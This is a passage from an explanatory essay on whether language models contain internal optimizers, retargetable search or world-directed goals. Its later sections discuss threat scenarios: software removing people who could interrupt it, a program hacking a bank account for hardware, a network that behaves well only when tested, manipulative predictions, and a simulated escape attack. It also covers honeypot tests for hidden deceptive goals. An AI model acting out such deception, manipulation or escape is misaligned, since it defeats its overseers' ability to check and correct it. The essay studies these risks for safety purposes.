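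This resembles the small change in Flint's definition, but it took 50 million steps of training to find. The agent also seems to have separate sets of weights for particular goals, and no common set that an experimenter could redirect to any goal. Every new reward was for something already useful in the normal game. Bush thinks the transplanted weights probably strengthened immediate associations, such as habits that help with gathering coal, rather than redirecting a long-term plan. If so, the agent has reflexes that can be at least partly retargeted, but no retargetable long-range reasoning.

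Agents that play Sokoban plan many moves ahead, but Bush notes that the game makes it infeasible to retarget them. Bush also suggests that language models might be easier to retarget, since their training text may have taught them goals about almost anything we would want. But if each goal came with its own habits, a language model would resemble a very large collection of separate systems, each serving one goal.

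### Is a prompt a new target?

The easiest way to change a rollout's target is to change the prompt. Rewriting a few words is a small change, so this fits Flint's definition if the rollout reliably reaches its target both before and after. It fits Wentworth's if the model passes the goal in the prompt to a planner that can serve many goals. But the prompt might only select one of the many behaviours the model learned from text. If the goal is familiar, the output could look the same either way.

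This could be tested on a chess network like Karvonen's. Adding the vector for high-rated play seems to have changed the kind of player that network was imitating. But its training data contained both weak and strong players, so it may only have switched between familiar styles. A better test would use a target that human players almost never have, such as getting checkmated as quickly as possible. A network that scores positions and selects by score could do this if the experimenter reversed the scores, while one that selects among familiar styles would have very few examples to imitate.

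The results from Llama-70B suggest that whether the target can be swapped may depend on the task. The same attention heads handle requests for fruit and for vehicles, so a prompt can supply a criterion to a shared mechanism. The failure with rhymes suggests that other prompts use a separate mechanism.

porby's view is that a prompt changes what there is to predict. In *FAQ*, porby considers whether "goal agnostic" describes an optimizer whose goal anyone can swap, and answers "Nope!" A goal agnostic system has no goal in the world to replace. porby thinks people can use a predictor's internal optimization to help with many tasks, but what that optimization serves is prediction.

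An optimizer with a swappable goal G takes a situation x and returns the plan with the highest score for that goal:

y* = argmax over y of S(x, y; G).

A predictor gives each continuation a probability, P(y | x, G), where the goal G is just another part of the text. Suppose someone in the text wants to get from Los Angeles to Seattle as fast as possible. The optimizer chooses a flight every time. If 30% of the people in such texts drive, perhaps because they are afraid of flying, an accurate predictor gives driving a 30% probability. Changing the goal to getting there as cheaply as possible could change both systems' outputs, so a change in the output doesn't tell us which kind of system we have.

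According to porby, even a strong chess player in a rollout may not care deeply about winning. porby suspects the simplest description of the player is closer to "an oddly shaped machine trying to reproduce a chess game log".

The answer also depends on whether we count the prompt as part of the system. In the discussion below the *FAQ*, porby says that a thermostat is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way, but that a thermostat set to 72 is not goal agnostic. Similarly, a network with a particular prompt could have a target in the world even if the network alone has none.

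porby doesn't rule out every optimizer with a swappable goal. One commenter proposed a tree-search program that leaves its scoring function blank for the user to fill in. porby agreed that a version of this could be goal agnostic, if its other parts also made dangerous behaviour negligibly likely by default. But the program would search over states of the world by default, while a predictor with an empty prompt would only produce some arbitrary string. The program's users would at least know that its scoring function was blank, because someone had written it that way. Nobody writes a trained network's goals, so researchers would have to look inside it to find out whether it already had one.

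## Is there an explicit objective inside, and what is it about?

Hubinger and colleagues count a network as a mesa-optimizer only if it explicitly represents the objective that guides its search. On a strict reading, the network has to hold a score for each option, as a chess program does for its moves. On a looser reading, it only has to compute which way to change an option to improve its score. Flint's square-root program does this, calculating the slope of its penalty but never the penalty itself.

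If we loosened the definition further and required only that the network's behaviour fit some score, whatever happens inside it, almost anything would qualify. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, note that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent. Suppose a number w goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4. With a step size of 1, the first change descends the loss −2w, and the second descends the loss 3w. By inventing a new loss for each change, we could describe even a random walk as optimization. The description is informative only if the loss keeps the same form from step to step and we can write it down before we know the changes.

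### Fitting a line with one attention layer

The clearest case of an objective inside a transformer comes from in-context learning, where a model uses examples in its prompt to get better at a task while its weights stay the same. For example, given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a language model will probably continue with "pain".

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can learn from examples by taking a step of gradient descent. Their layer leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns the matches between queries and keys into proportions that add up to one. Without it, the layer's output at the current position is

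output = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q),

where q is the current query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i.

Now take a prompt that lists pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then gives a new input x, for which the network has to predict y. One method is to fit a line, y = wx, by looking for the w with the smallest squared error:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The slope of this loss is Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. A step of gradient descent from a starting weight w₀, with step size η, therefore gives

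w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) xᵢ.

Multiplying both sides by x gives the new prediction:

w₁x = w₀x + Σ η(yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) (xᵢ x).

The sum on the right has the same form as the attention layer's output. The key is xᵢ, the query is x, and the value is the starting weight's error on that pair, multiplied by the step size. If the residual stream already holds the starting prediction, w₀x, the layer only has to add the rest. The weight w belongs to a small model that exists only for this prompt, and the network's own weights don't change.

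Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2. The slope at 0 is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so the weight moves from 0 to 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer gets the same answer without computing the new weight. It multiplies its keys, 1 and 2, by the query, 3, to get match strengths of 3 and 6. Its values are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so its output is 0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.

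One step gives the exact answer here only because a step size of 0.2 happens to suit these pairs. If the second pair were (3, 6), which lies on the same line, the first step would change the weight to 4 and the prediction to 12, and a second step would return the weight to 0. Training has to find a step size that works well on average across many prompts.

The layer computes the error on each pair and combines these errors according to the formula for the slope, but it never computes the loss itself, which falls from 10 to 0 in this example. So the layer has an explicit objective on the looser reading but not on the strict one.

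A sceptic could describe the same sum without mentioning optimization. When the starting weight is 0, the errors are just the y values, so the layer adds up remembered answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. We can't tell from a single step from zero which description is better, but a second step would help because it depends on the errors left after the first.

### From regression problems to next-token prediction

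In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks directly on regression problems and scored only the final answer, so it isn't very surprising that the networks learned a regression algorithm. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to how language models learn in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, where they trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence.

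Each item was a list of numbers giving the state of a simulated system. In the simplest version, the next state was the current one multiplied by a matrix W, plus some noise. The researchers drew a new random W for every sequence, so a network could not do well by memorizing one. It had to estimate W from the states it had already received. The hypothesis was that it would do this by reducing

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²,

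where Φ is the running estimate of W and the sum covers every consecutive pair of states up to time t. This is the squared error from the line-fitting example, with each state as an input and the next state as its answer.

The attention layer can work as described only if each position holds both an input and its answer, but the network receives one state at a time. The researchers therefore expected an early layer to copy the previous state into the current position. After training, probes could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

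The evidence is strongest for networks with a single linear attention layer, because the researchers could read the algorithm directly from the weights, and it matched the gradient-descent formula almost exactly. Deeper linear networks also had a simple structure, in which 16 numbers could replace 3,200 for each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimizer, so they turned to probes, which could predict the next state better from later layers than from earlier ones. That pattern would appear if each layer reduced the error further, but it would also appear in almost any network that builds up its answer gradually.

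Standard transformers, which use softmax, gave similar results. The researchers wrote an algorithm that rescales the data over several layers so that a gradient step gets closer to the best answer. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of this algorithm. This agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible without trying to match the transformer. Still, two different procedures can have the same error curve, so this is weaker evidence than a match between weights. The pattern also held when the researchers hid part of the system's state or made its behaviour nonlinear.

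The researchers gave the networks a list of unrelated questions with their answers, in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks improved with more examples, but not as much as they could have, because they had learned to pair every item with the one after it. As well as fitting y₁ to x₁, they tried to fit x₂ to y₁, which is unrelated to it. These false pairs even made the predictions worse for a while before they improved, which also happens in language models. The optimizer in these networks was therefore reducing its error at predicting each item from the one before, since an optimizer for answering the questions would have ignored the false pairs.

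von Oswald and colleagues call this a toy model of mesa-optimization, and they acknowledge that their simulated systems are far from language. Real text is made of discrete tokens and has grammar, topics and characters, so a squared error between lists of numbers may have no close counterpart there.

### When does training find this optimizer?

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that training can lead to such an optimizer, at least in a simple case. They study a single linear attention layer that learns to predict sequences in which each state is the previous one multiplied by a diagonal matrix. The proof requires certain averages over the first state of each sequence to cancel out, which happens, for example, if the state's coordinates are independent, follow the same distribution and have a mean of zero. They also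 assume that the layer's weights start with a simple diagonal structure. Under these assumptions, training converges to a layer that takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a matrix of zeros.

Even then, the optimizer may predict badly. If the first state comes from a normal distribution, the layer's predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence, because one step with a fixed step size doesn't get close enough to the right matrix. One step is enough if each sequence starts from a state with only one nonzero number, always of the same size.

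The result generally fails when the data don't meet the condition. Zheng and colleagues analyse sequences that always start from a list of ones, and prove that training then doesn't produce ordinary gradient descent unless the experimenter stops some of the weights from changing. In their simulations, the trained layer seemed to take a preconditioned step, one that is longer in some directions than in others. They conjecture that the same will happen in other cases outside their condition. A preconditioned step can still reduce the error, so their negative result counts only against ordinary gradient descent, and the layer may still be optimizing in another way.

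### Do language models learn from prompts this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent on its prompt. The second is that training on natural text produces such weights. The line-fitting example supports only the first claim.

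They give several reasons to doubt the second. For LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, they calculate that the 2022 construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument isn't decisive, because von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that their construction isn't unique. Only certain products of the matrices have to match, and two matrices with few zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

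Their argument from order is stronger. Swapping the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) leaves the prediction at 6, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But a language model's answers depend on the order of its examples. Shen and colleagues confirmed this by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders. So the model probably doesn't take a single step on all its examples at once. It might still take a separate step on each example in turn, in which case the order could matter.

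Shen and colleagues also compared putting examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods changed its output probabilities in different ways. They tried fine-tuning the whole model and some of its parts, but an optimizer inside the forward pass might instead be adjusting a much smaller model that exists only in the activations, like w in the line-fitting example. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

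Dherin and colleagues proved in 2025 that adding text to a transformer's prompt has exactly the same effect on its output as leaving the text out and changing some of the network's weights in a particular way. As the prompt grows, these changes take the form of gradient descent. This does not settle the question in favour of gradient descent, because the theorem holds for any prompt, including one with no examples in it, and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. The network never carries out the weight change, which is only an equivalent way to calculate the output. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that the form of gradient descent comes partly from a rewriting trick that works for any series of changes.

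We learn more about optimization from their result when the loss is one we could have written down beforehand. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, they find that the loss is the same squared error as in the line-fitting example. They also report that, in transformers trained to learn linear functions from a prompt, the implied weight changes closely match those from real fine-tuning.

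Other researchers explain in-context learning without relying on a particular algorithm. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that it follows from training on sequences from many sources. If a text begins in French, for instance, the rest is probably in French too, so a good predictor has to adapt to the earlier text. A network could do this by Bayesian inference, working out how likely each source is given the text so far. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists gradient descent and Bayesian inference as two theoretical perspectives on in-context learning.

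Both explanations can be true. For the simulated linear systems, the matrix that minimizes squared error plus a small penalty on large entries is also the most probable matrix given the data, so von Oswald and colleagues also describe their algorithm as a form of Bayesian inference. If we found that a language model makes Bayesian predictions, we still wouldn't know whether it arrives at them by gradient descent, or whether it computes an error at all.

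### What the objective is about

If a language model contains an optimizer like this, the optimizer's objective is to reduce prediction error on the tokens in the prompt. In the line-fitting example, the layer adjusts w to better predict answers that are already in the prompt. The layer can't change those answers, so it can reduce the error only by changing w.

The prompt also determines which w is best. If the pairs were (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer would move w to 3 and predict 9. Training determined the kind of error the layer reduces, but each prompt supplies the data. If the numbers were drug doses and patients' responses, the layer would do the same arithmetic, and nothing in that arithmetic would represent the patients getting better.

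We could make this objective explicit even on the strict reading by adding a circuit that computes L(w) and stores it. The stored number would rate the network's current w, but only by how well w fits the pairs in the prompt. Whether an objective is explicit is therefore a separate question from what it is about.

### Goals that belong to the characters

Representing goals of a more familiar kind can also help a network predict text. Suppose a crime novel is about a man who wants his aunt's money and a detective who wants to catch him. A network that represents both goals can better predict what each character will say. The network represents these goals as facts about the characters, much as it might represent a bishop's position as a fact about a chess game. It can represent both at once even though they conflict.

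Finding a goal in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network is pursuing it. A causal intervention may not show this either. If an experimenter changed the nephew's represented goal from money to revenge, the rest of the story should change, whether the network was trying to help him succeed or only predicting what he would do.

To tell these apart, we need cases where they lead to different outputs. One is a story that has shown the nephew to be hopelessly careless. An accurate predictor would give a high probability to his leaving fingerprints on the safe, but a network driven by his goal would make him wear gloves. Karvonen's chess network seems to have behaved like the predictor when it gave good moves a low probability on scrambled boards. Another case is a text without the nephew, such as a weather report. If the network represents his goal only to predict him,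 the goal should have no effect there. If the goal did influence the weather report, it would be much harder to explain as part of a character.

### Looking for a goal in a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for signs of a goal in GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and activations. At each step, the model received a complete map of a grid as text and chose one move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to mazes. The model made fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start with the goal, which suggests that it was following the layout rather than, for instance, favouring one corner. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

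The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the residual stream at the last few tokens before the model began to reason. The best probe, a small neural network, correctly identified roughly 70% of the squares. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares from the true goal, even in the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues used these blurred maps to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They take this to mean that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map and not from the lack of a goal. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal, so even a random mistake will often look right on a slightly different map. In most conditions, the real grid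 also matched the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. They suggest this was because the probe had to choose one square for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidates for each, the reconstructed maps matched the moves better than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right.

Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity from before the model reasoned, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five right 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. Using activity from after the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time but was worse at predicting five or more moves. The researchers interpret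 this as reasoning shifting the model's activity from the overall route to the next step.

None of this shows that the model uses the goal location the probes found. To test that, Arghal and colleagues copied activity into the original run from versions of the grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect on the moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so we learn little from it about a goal inside the model. The researchers say that establishing a causal link is still an open problem.

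A successful edit would also leave open whether the goal was the model's own. The prompt told GPT-OSS-20B which square to reach, and a network predicting the log of somebody else's walk would need to represent that square too. (Even a goal that did drive this model could have come from its training beyond prediction.)

Behavioural measures have the same problem, even when they allow for a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then measures how far it uses those abilities in the full task. This helps to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that can but doesn't. But a model that accurately predicts a character would score well or badly depending on how hard-working that character is.

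### Can a probe ever identify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can establish its goal. One of their reasons is that different mechanisms can serve the same goal, so a probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one network may not detect it in another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but it did no better than chance.

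That result shows less than they claim. It concerns raw weights, whereas most probes for goals in language models use activations from a single model. We could also probably sort the small networks by task without a probe, by running each one on examples from both tasks and checking which examples it classifies correctly. If so, the networks do differ in a way that depends on their task, and the classifier failed to find that difference.

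Rajcic and Søgaard's other reason is that a goal can depend on something outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for anything yellow, without representing cheese. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), in which mice's brains represented how far the mice had got through a task. They interpret this to mean that the mice could reach a goal without explicitly representing it. Similarly, the attention layer reduces an error without computing the loss. A probe designed only to detect a stored goal could miss both cases.

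They also argue that we can always describe a goal more finely. For example, the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The line-fitting example has the same kind of uncertainty. If we double the loss and halve the step size, the layer makes exactly the same predictions, so we can't tell from its behaviour which loss is the real one. But both versions measure error on the pairs in the prompt, so we may still be able to tell whether an objective concerns the text or the world when we can't identify it exactly.

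## Can a network meet these definitions and have no preferences about the world?

Even if researchers find an optimizer inside a predictor and can read its objective, they still have to work out whether the network chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, distinguishes two meanings of the term in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). The first covers anything that runs an optimization algorithm, and the second covers anything that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do.

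A system can run an optimization algorithm without steering its environment, and the reverse is also possible. A linear program solver finds the best values for some quantities under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest mix of foods that meets a nutritional standard. If someone wired its output to a robot's motors, we would have no reason to expect the robot to head anywhere in particular. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up its actions in a table steers its environment but runs no optimization algorithm internally.

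Skalse thinks some arguments about AI risk conflate the two senses. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes software that plans its own search for a solution and might find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. Skalse thinks Bostrom doesn't explain why a program that is good at searching would start choosing outputs that change its surroundings.

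One commenter objected that every solver is a physical machine that rearranges matter, so it already optimizes its environment. Skalse replied by comparing two computers. One solves linear programs very quickly, and the other solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two are clearly different, and the first may be the better solver.

Another commenter gives an example that is harder to dismiss, in which a system looks for the program that will answer a question soonest and rates each candidate by how long it would really take. One candidate might use the computer's circuits to send radio signals to a nearby router, hack a bank account, order faster hardware and finish early, which would give it the best rating. The commenter suggests rating candidates by a fixed formula that estimates their speed, so that stealing hardware wouldn't improve a rating. The system would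 still search through programs, but it would no longer take their effects on the world into account.

### Four questions about a search

The definitions of an optimizer leave several questions mixed together:

- What are the options? A network might compare moves, words, or plans for a robbery.
- What is the score about? It might be an error on the examples in a prompt, or the money a robbery would bring in.
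- Where does the score come from? The weights might fix it for every input, or the input might set it.
- Does the network score each option by what would happen if the network produced it as output?

We can tell whether the network has a preference about the world only from the answer to the last question. A system's options and scores can both be about the world without giving the system a reason to change it. One of Skalse's commenters imagines writing down how the world works as a logical formula, then using a very powerful solver to find actions that would achieve some goal. The solver would compare actions in the world by their results. But if it worked by trying every combination, it would try them in the same order whether or not anyone would read the answer.

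A score that the weights fix for every input isn't enough to give a network preferences about the world either. The attention layer that fits a line reduces the same kind of error on every prompt, and it can only do so by changing its own estimate. If a network does choose outputs for their effects, the source of the score matters because we can use it to tell whether the network does so always or only on certain inputs.

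Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). He calls an algorithm's processing "within-universe" if no step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Pre-caching meets this definition because the network computes information early only for use in its own later computation. Byrnes expects predictors to contain mesa-optimizers that compare several ways of making a guess. If one of them uses a poor criterion, the network will guess badly, which he considers a capability problem rather than a safety problem.

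Hubinger objected that a network might try to affect the world even if training never rewarded it for that, because such a network could be the simplest one that does well in training. Byrnes replied that the reason training settled on a weight's value is separate from what the weight does. A weight might be 1.2345 because that value scored best, and the same weight might also be part of a trick that exploits a flaw in the computer's memory chips. If so, it would have had a different value on chips without the flaw, and the network is choosing steps for their effects on the world, regardless of how training found it.

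A network can also forecast the effects of its outputs without choosing outputs for those effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes such a predictor. It might forecast that publishing a high probability of a bank run would frighten customers, and still give its best estimate of that probability. Finding that a network represents the effects of its outputs therefore doesn't show that it chooses outputs for those effects. To show that, we would also have to change the represented effects and see whether the network chose a different output for that reason.

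### A chess predictor with a search inside

To see how the definitions come apart, imagine a transformer that has learned only to predict moves in recorded games, and suppose we can read its whole algorithm. In some position it considers three moves, and an internal search gives them win chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The network also estimates from the text what kind of player is about to move, and stores the estimate as a number, b. It then gives each move a probability proportional to

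exp(b × win chance).

For a strong player, b is 10. The three values are about 8,103, 403 and 3, so the best move gets 8,103 out of 8,509, or 0.95.

| Player | b | Move with a 0.9 win chance | Move with a 0.6 win chance | Move with a 0.1 win chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Weak | 1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Trying to lose | −10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

(The weak player's probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

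This network has a retargetable internal search. It considers moves, scores them and favours some based on their scores, and reversing the sign of b makes the same machinery favour the worst move. It is also a mesa-optimizer, even on the strict reading, because it holds a number for each move and uses it to pick out the moves that do well. When the player is trying to lose, we have to treat the objective as b × win chance, because the network then favours moves with a low chance of winning.

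Whether something counts as an optimizer under Flint's definition depends on the unit considered. A forward pass probably doesn't qualify, because it has nothing to return to after a disturbance. A rollout with b at 10 qualifies if it tends to reach won games from many positions and still wins after someone inserts a blunder. With b at −10, its target is a lost game. With b at 1, it hardly has a target, because the moves it samples have an average win chance of 0.63, compared with 0.53 for random moves. An inserted blunder might also lower b, as the random opening moves seem to have done in Karvonen's network, and the rollout would then stop tending toward a win.

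The network still has no preference about who wins. It scores a move by what would follow if the player made it. Its own output is three probabilities, and nothing inside the network scores them. Hubinger, commenting on Skalse's post, defines an agent as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. The network is not an agent by this definition, because it searches over the player's actions.

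Suppose the game took place in 1950, and a note in the input explains that a machine will switch the network off if it gives the best move a probability above 0.5. The player in 1950 knew nothing about the machine, so the note has no bearing on what he played, and the network should still answer 0.95. If it answered 0.49, we would suspect that it was choosing outputs for their effects. (An experimenter would need a control, because a strange note could make the network treat the text as fiction. One option is a note with nearly the same wording, in which the machine does nothing.)

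### The same search with a different score

The score could instead reward moves that make the later text easier to predict. Suppose the best move leads to a complicated position, where the network expects to give the moves that follow an average probability of only 0.2. The average is 0.4 after the middling move and 0.9 after the losing move, which leads to a long forced sequence. The network uses these averages in place of the win chances, with b fixed at 10 for every input.

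The probabilities become 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. To two decimal places, these match what the original network gave for a player trying to lose, so we couldn't tell the two networks apart from their output in this position. Their outputs would differ if the input made it clear that the record ends after this move. With nothing left to predict, all three options would be equally good for the altered network, so it would give each a probability of a third. The original network would still give the losing move 0.99.

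| Test | Score is the chance of winning | Score is how predictable the later text will be |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing system (forward pass) | Probably not | Probably not |
| Optimizing system (rollout) | Yes, if b is far enough from zero | Yes, if the text reliably becomes predictable |
| Retargetable internal search | Yes | Yes |
| Mesa-optimizer | Yes | Yes |
| World-directed preference | No | Yes |
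| Goal agnostic | Can be | No |

The score for predictability gives the network an incentive to influence what happens, because the network now rates each move by what will follow if it outputs that move. The score for winning created no such incentive, even though winning sounds like more of a goal in the world than having predictable text to read. In a rollout, what follows may include replies from a person, and the network would favour outputs that get people to reply predictably. Byrnes describes a failure of this kind in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), where a predictor in an interactive setting starts giving manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

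The altered network's preference is also unconditional, because its weights fix the score no matter who is playing. If a particular phrase in the input turned on the new score, the preference would still be directed at the world, but only on inputs with that phrase. The altered network predicts recorded games very badly. Whenever a strong player makes the best move, its penalty is about 7.0, compared with 0.05 for the original. These poor predictions are one reason to doubt that training on prediction would produce the altered network.

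### Does it matter how the network works?

porby's definition of goal agnosticism leaves the mechanism open. In the discussion below the *FAQ*, a commenter asked about a system that wants to be goal agnostic. porby answered that if it behaves that way in all circumstances then it is goal agnostic, and the wanting is "an implementation detail".

That works as a definition, but nobody can observe a system in all circumstances. A network might predict accurately whenever it could be in training or under test, and pursue some other goal the rest of the time. porby accepts that some setting of the weights would do this but strongly doubts that training on prediction would find it. Tests of behaviour might never expose such a network, so researchers would need to know how it works to find out whether it meets porby's definition.

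A change in behaviour when the input changes also doesn't show that a preference has changed. porby gives the example of someone who dislikes bread (−1), likes cheese (100) and loves garlic (1,000). Offered cheese or garlic bread, they take the garlic bread, which is worth 999. They still dislike bread, but their love of garlic outweighs it. Similarly, a predictor could have a slight preference about the world that rarely changes its output, and checking only its most likely token would miss it.

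Requiring only that a system have no unconditional preferences is a weak test. The box that contains InertBot and DevilBot passes, but when the switch is set to DevilBot, it chooses outputs for the harm they will do, and porby remarks that it probably won't let anyone switch it back. The chess predictor passes for a better reason, because no value of b makes it choose outputs for their effects.

porby doesn't count a predictor as goal agnostic if it has learned to imitate one specific person in all conditions. People have preferences about the world that hold across situations, so the imitation would show them too. This is a stricter verdict than the one we get by asking how the network scores its options, because the network might score actions only as that person's actions. In use, the two could be impossible to tell apart. A predictor of many different people is another matter, since porby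 expects the preferences they all share to shrink as the variety of people, games and programs in the data grows.

### Can we describe anything as having preferences?

We can describe any system as having only conditional preferences, so porby's test is whether we can also describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the world.

But descriptions of that kind are easy to invent too. We could say that a predictor wants every text in the world to continue in the most likely way. This is a preference about the world, it holds for every input, and it fits what the predictor does. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives another example, using decision problems in which an agent sees only part of its environment (POMDPs). It shows that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation as an agent that influences its surroundings, although the influence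 exists only in the interpretation.

porby partly avoids this by requiring the conditional description to be one of the simplest that fits. However, people disagree about which descriptions are simple. In the comments on *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), its author, Matthew Barnett, considers a person who has orders to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Barnett thinks it unnatural to say that this person maximises one odd objective that covers both cases, when we could just describe the rule. Hubinger finds objectives made of separate pieces quite natural.

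We can make progress by asking what a system would do if its outputs had different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions came to have different consequences. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

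0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. Trying to go left gives it the 0.70 chance, and a mouse that learned about the ice and wanted cheese would switch. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe got wider, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent, however well it stops the water.

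This test rules out many invented preferences, because they fit what a system has done but fail to predict what it would do after a change. To apply the test to a predictor, we must change the effects of the network's outputs and leave the effects of the characters' actions alone. If the rules of chess changed, a good predictor would predict different moves because the players would adapt. If only the way people used its probabilities changed, a network without preferences about the world would give the same probabilities.

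### A rollout that plays to win

When the chess predictor plays a strong player's side of a real game, its rollouts steer towards winning. Similarly, a language model running a company's email in the character of a ruthless manager could harm the company's rivals even if the network had no preference about them. *FAQ* raises the same objection, that goal agnosticism doesn't matter if the outcome is the same.

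porby's answer is that the outcomes match only in some cases. Suppose a computer with unlimited power looks for whatever actions make it least likely to lose at chess, and nothing else counts. It would beat people, and so would a good predictor of superhuman play. But the predictor has learned how players behave in general, and players don't usually poison their opponents. The unlimited search would consider poison along with every other option. porby concedes that anyone who optimizes a character hard, without great care, will probably get a bad result, because the pressures that keep a network close to prediction don't apply to the characters it produces.

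Hubinger, in *Agents vs. Predictors* (2023), compares a network that predicts what a deceptive AI would do with an AI that is itself deceptive. He judges them similarly dangerous when they act directly in the world, but thinks researchers have more ways to detect and control the predictor. One test, which he credits to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez, is to fill the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that wants to behave well should still do so, while a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and continue the bad behavior.

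Another test uses a honeypot, a situation designed to convince a model that nobody is checking, so that it will reveal a hidden goal. Suppose 99% of deceptive models would recognise the trap. A model that is itself deceptive is probably one of them, and will give nothing away however often we repeat the test. A predictor of deceptive models draws on the whole range, so about one answer in 100 should reveal something. With 300 independent samples, the chance of at least one such answer is

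1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The test assumes that the predictor doesn't settle on one kind of deceptive model from clues earlier in the prompt. Another way to distinguish a predictor from an agent is to tell the model what most helpful AIs do and see whether its behavior changes. Hubinger also warns that this would change the behavior of an agent as well as a predictor, because what helpful AIs do is evidence about what helps.

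Characters in rollouts may also be worse at steering than the people they resemble. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), the structure of the training data can lead a model to simulate agents that are systematically wrong about the consequences of their actions and about what they will do next. For instance, a simulated chess player might avoid a sound sacrifice because the players in the data often failed to follow one up. These errors offer little lasting protection, because further training on a model's own outputs often removes them, according to the same paper. Such training is a central part of how developers turn predictors into assistants.

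Byrnes raises the possibility that the network's own processing could take on a character's aims. Suppose a predictor models a person who suspects the world is a simulation and tries to break out of it. To predict this person well, the network might work through the steps of an attack on the computer it is running on, and in doing so carry out the attack. Although the attempt began as a prediction, the network would now be taking some steps because of their expected effects outside the algorithm. Byrnes is mildly optimistic that a larger system built around the predictor could learn to avoid this.

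### How far is a harmless search from a harmful one?

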